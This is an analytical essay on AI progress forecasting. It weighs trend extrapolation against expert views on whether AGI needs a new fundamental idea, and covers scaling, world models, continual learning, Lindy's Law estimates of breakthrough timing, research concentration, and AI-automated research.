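The Forecasting Research Institute compared its participants' forecasts with two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. These results cover weapons, energy and climate as well as AI, and many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit mechanical rules.

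Within AI, extrapolating trends works best on benchmarks that already have several years of results. Some of the people who underestimated progress on Cybench in 2025 explained that the tasks looked hard, and they hadn't extended the existing trend. In 2021, MATH had almost no past results to extrapolate from, and assuming no change would have given 6.9%, an even worse forecast than the crowd's. Christiano likewise said in 2022 that he saw essentially no trend to follow for the olympiad.

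After the gold medals, a forum post claimed that *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*. The calculation started from OpenAI's o3, which could do 20-minute tasks with 80% reliability. It added three months for the time since o3's release and six more because companies have better models than they sell, and assumed that the length of mathematics tasks AI can do doubles every three months. Three doublings give 160 minutes, well over the 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem. A reply objected that it is easy to adjust such a calculation once the answer is known. Without the extra six months, the result is 40 minutes, and the post's method would have predicted that AI would miss the gold medal.

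## Does the next big advance need an idea nobody has yet?

Nearly everyone in this debate expects next year's models to be better than this year's. People disagree about whether today's methods, with more compute and steady refinement, can produce AI that learns and works as flexibly as a person. If so, a company could list the remaining steps and schedule them. Otherwise, someone has to invent a new method first, and nobody knows how long that will take.

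### The view that the main ideas already exist

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, gave the boldest version of this view in June 2025, in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He expects people looking back from 2035 to name three fundamental concepts: language models built from transformers, scaled-up pretraining, and reasoning. He also expects models to handle more kinds of input, such as images, and thinks refining all this will be very hard, but he expects no other new fundamental concepts.

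McGrew's main evidence is that, as he recalls, the roadmap was already fairly obvious to OpenAI's staff in 2020, when they had just trained GPT-3. They planned to scale up pretraining and add other kinds of input until a model could operate a computer, and they were starting to experiment with using more compute per answer. By 2021 they were developing the idea of reasoning. All of this eventually worked. He also said that the next big step in pretraining would have to wait for new data centres, which fits the slow years in OpenAI's loss curve and the steep fall in 2026.

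This is a good record, but McGrew described it afterwards, when he knew which plans had succeeded. It also covers about five years, while his forecast covers ten.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in September 2026, saying people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first AGI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. He was launching the product at the time, and whether he is right depends mostly on how one defines AGI.

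### Has scaling stopped paying off?

Few people have gained more from scale than Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*). 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) summarises his reasons: he doubts that more data, parameters and compute can repeat the leaps of the past decade, though they still bring improvements, and he thinks models generalise far worse than people do.

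Sutskever's periods are a little too tidy, since reasoning models were a new idea and arrived in the middle of his age of scaling. He also still wants more compute. In July 2026 Nvidia invested in his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), in a deal that should give it about ten times as much capacity for training. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Sutskever said SSI had research worth scaling up. SSI hasn't published that research, so outsiders can't tell whether he has found the kind of idea he says the field needs.

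Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also expects a big new idea. By March 2026 he had bet that somebody would find an architecture "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". Gary Marcus quotes the bet in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and takes it as an admission that scaling can't reach AGI, but in the quoted words Altman says only that a better design exists. If the present design keeps scaling, going without another idea as big as the transformer would only delay progress, by two or three years on Ho and colleagues' estimate.

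Sara Hooker, who runs the start-up Adaption Labs, made a stronger claim in The Indian Express' *‘Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans’* in February 2026, saying that scaling laws were broken and that "just making the model bigger is done". OpenAI's pretraining loss then began to fall much faster. OpenAI attributes most of that acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, so pretraining was still improving its models.

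Hooker also predicted, more narrowly, that nobody would make their model four times larger in the following year. Outsiders can't check this because the leading companies don't publish their models' sizes, but the modest compute behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models is consistent with it. She was also optimistic about RL and about giving models more compute per answer, and both kept working.

Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, says the 12-person panel behind Stanford's five-yearly review of AI found that developers were running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the leading models cost too much. The panel expects the next gains to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason. Companies already know how to do the last two.

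### Does success in mathematics carry over?

Marcus has argued for years that language models lack something basic. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discussed a 2-billion-parameter model that still made multiplication mistakes after training on 50 million arithmetic examples. He concluded that such models don't truly understand multiplication, however much data they train on. Three years later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even if Claude doesn't "truly understand" multiplication, we can't use that to predict what models will be unable to do.

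Marcus is now more careful. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that the method will work elsewhere. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided Claude for months. They also relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written in it. Biology and business have no equivalent of Lean or its library.

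Marcus is right that Claude had human guidance. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steering Claude to the right version of the full problem. But he also says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and credits it with a step he expects to astonish other mathematicians. That is hard to reconcile with Marcus's remark that he had heard of no new techniques in the proof.

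Marcus also calls Lean a solving system, which overstates what it does. Somebody or something else has to think of the argument. Lean then checks that it has no gaps, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

His strongest point is that mathematics gives a model clear feedback and most work doesn't. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, made the same point in October about a large set of results from OpenAI. The results could be a step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean that works nowhere else, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed the procedure, the failure rate or the training data. Those details would help show which it is, but a better test would be to give the same model long projects in law or biology and have experts grade the results without knowing who did the work.

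### The physical world

Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks led to AlexNet, left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build something other than language models. In October 2026 he granted that language models excel at coding and mathematics, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). But he said no robot can do what a 10-year-old can, and no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in hours. He thinks that a system can act safely only if it can predict the consequences of its actions, and that most of the world is much harder to predict than text.

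He supports this with arithmetic reported in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A language model may train on 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 100 terabytes in total. So a small child has received more data than the model, nearly all of it about the physical world.

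Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one second of a child's view is nearly the same as the next. The comparison suggests that text leaves a lot out, but a transformer might still be able to learn the missing part from video.

LeCun proposes a world model, a network that learns how the world changes in response to actions. His design, called JEPA, compresses its input into an abstract summary and predicts how the summary will change, rather than predicting every pixel. Transformer reports that a robot using one version moved objects it had never seen when commanded to.

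Nothing in 2026 refuted LeCun's claims about robots and cars. His description of mathematics as a predictable sort of task was less convincing, since some of Claude's steps left an expert mathematician in awe. The next year or two should be more informative. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla formula, expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027. McGrew said in 2025 that robotics companies were already building on existing language and vision models. If robots built on those models succeed, the gap will have narrowed without a new idea. If they stall and JEPA robots succeed, LeCun will have identified the missing idea years in advance.

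### Learning from little, and learning on the job

Sceptics also point to sample efficiency, meaning how much practice a learner needs to acquire a skill. A writer for Transformer learned to drive in 50 supervised hours. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. If the writer averaged 30 miles an hour, Waymo's real miles alone amount to over 130,000 times as much practice. The gap is enormous, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because the writer had already spent years watching the world, and Waymo's cars kept adding miles after they could drive well.

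To find out whether scale closes the 130,000-fold gap, researchers could teach successive models a skill absent from their training data and measure how much practice each one needs. The rate of decline would matter. If every tenfold increase in compute halved the practice needed, closing the gap would take 17 such increases, or about 24 years at today's fivefold annual growth. If each increase cut the practice tenfold, it would take about seven years. No decline at all would mean that scale doesn't help, but a 24-year wait would also be a good reason to look for a new idea.

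The other gap is continual learning. Developers fix a model's parameters when training ends, so the model doesn't gain lasting skills from its work as a new employee would. When a network does train on new material, it tends to lose old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Opinions on how hard this is to solve differ widely:

- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" in 2025 that nobody would solve within a few years, and Sutskever agreed that it was a major bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.
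- Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that August that it might be easier than it seems, and a colleague, Sholto Douglas, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.
- Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with methods that he and Khurram Javed are developing at their start-up, Oak Lab.

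Pachocki said in spring 2026 that this debate confused him. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he agrees that continual learning is the goal but says OpenAI has worked towards it since GPT-3. A model can already learn from examples and instructions in its prompt, and he expects scale and RL to make it much better at this. Hooker objects that this kind of learning leaves the parameters unchanged, so what the model learns doesn't last beyond the prompt.

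To help settle this, a company could give a model six months of work that depends on facts and habits it couldn't have learned in training, let it keep notes, and measure whether it makes fewer mistakes in the sixth month than in the first. A second system would do the same work but also update its parameters. If the first system did as well as the second, Pachocki's route would be enough. If it did worse, and larger models did worse by the same margin, developers would need a new method. Without a test like this, nobody can say whether Douglas's "satisfying" solution has arrived.

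### When might the next big idea come?

Even if AI does need a new idea, the wait may be short. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Suppose that the last comparable idea is T years old and that today is a random moment between that idea and the next. Then the share of the wait that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The next idea comes within t years if that share is at least T ÷ (T + t), so:

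chance of another idea within t years = 1 − T ÷ (T + t) = t ÷ (T + t)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance of another idea that large within three years (3 ÷ (9 + 3)) and a 50% chance within nine. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs such an idea should take seriously the possibility that it arrives in the late 2020s.

The answer depends on which past ideas count. The table applies the formula to the entries in Alexander's own list.

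| An idea counts if it is as big as | Years since then | Chance within 3 years | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (2024) | 2 | 60% | 82% |
| Training chatbots on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% | 69% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 50% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 36% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 5% | 13% |

McGrew counts reasoning as fundamental, so by this rule his forecast of nothing comparable by 2035 has only an 18% chance.

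The formula also uses a single date and ignores the rest of the record. Alexander's list has two ideas at least as big as the transformer in the 59 years since 1967. At that average rate, the chance of another within three years is about 10%. The formula also gives silly answers just after a breakthrough, since a day after the transformer appeared, it would have given a 50% chance of another within a day.

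Alexander notes that ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but that the number of researchers is growing very fast. He thinks these effects roughly cancel in most fields and that AI may progress faster. If research effort doubled every three years and ideas came in proportion to effort, the next three years would contain more research than the past nine, and the 25% would rise to 53%. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that research productivity across the economy has halved about every 13 years. Including that decline lowers the 53% only to 47%.

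None of these numbers is the probability that someone will find the particular idea sceptics want. The next advance as big as the transformer might make training much cheaper without improving continual learning.

Alexander also argues that forecasters can extend the current trend whether or not scaling stalls. While language models keep improving, companies have little reason to risk money on alternatives. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try ideas they already have, before progress resumes from where it stopped. That requires a workable alternative to be available, and his own list has a gap of 43 years between multi-layer networks and modern deep learning. His 25% may also be too high if companies neglect alternatives for now, because fewer people are looking for them.

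### Are researchers looking in fewer places?

Lu and colleagues tried to measure this with 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally attention was spread across keywords each year. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword gets the same attention and approaches 1 if a single keyword gets all of it. It stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, to 0.33 in 2025. AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to over 55%.

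They also recorded 918,862 changes in a researcher's main subject, and 53.81% of these moves ended in AI. The other 46% were moves out of AI or between other subjects, so departures could have offset much of AI's gain. But AI still gained more researchers than it lost every year.

Next, the researchers treated each noun that appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years as an idea. The number of active ideas rose after each breakthrough and later fell below what a fitted growth curve predicted. The fall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. Another may have begun since 2022, but they say it is too early to be sure. They conclude that a bigger breakthrough draws in more of the field and leaves less variety in the ideas from which someone might build the next one. They found a similar cycle in structural biology.

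There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out that people can describe a new method in old words, so a count of new nouns can miss new ideas. Companies don't publish much of their research, so the data leave out many of the people most likely to find the next architecture. Inequality between keywords would rise as AI became a larger part of computer science, even if AI researchers worked on as many different things as before. That inequality also didn't rise after AlexNet, so attention narrowed after one breakthrough but not as part of a regular pattern. And AI kept producing more new nouns than other fields did.

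If Lu and colleagues are nonetheless right, short-term roadmaps should become more accurate and long-term ones more likely to fail. When most researchers refine the same design, their next few steps are easy to guess. But fewer researchers then work on alternatives, so a replacement could come late and from somewhere unexpected, as convolutional networks did in 2012.

### Could AI find the ideas itself?

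A shortage of people working on unusual ideas would matter less if AI could search for those ideas. Altman suggested using AI to look for the new architecture. In OpenAI's essay on its loss curve, Pachocki thinks deep learning research could change as suddenly as mathematics did, with an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027. He notes that researchers in the field have often missed simple insights for years.

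He presents this as a possibility and gives no probability. So far AI's contributions have been smaller. In the spring he described a few minor but useful ideas from internal models. By November he reported that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, though he attributed only a small part of the year's acceleration to automation.

Marcus's objection about feedback is weaker for AI research than for law or biology. Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's post, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI. Pretraining has a clear test, which is whether a new method lowers the loss. But Lean can check a proof with little compute, whereas testing a training method can take a lot, and a small test may not show which method is best at large scale. A company could therefore have thousands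 of plausible ideas from AI and too few chips to find the good ones. However, the transformer's inventors needed very little compute, so a valuable idea doesn't always need a large experiment.

Informed people disagree about how much AI development could accelerate. Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that it will accelerate enough to produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%.

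Nobody could list an avalanche's advances on a roadmap beforehand, but forecasters might still predict the avalanche itself if companies published how many of their design changes came from AI and how much each change lowered the loss. The avalanche's speed would depend on what companies allowed. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough for developers to use the full acceleration safely.
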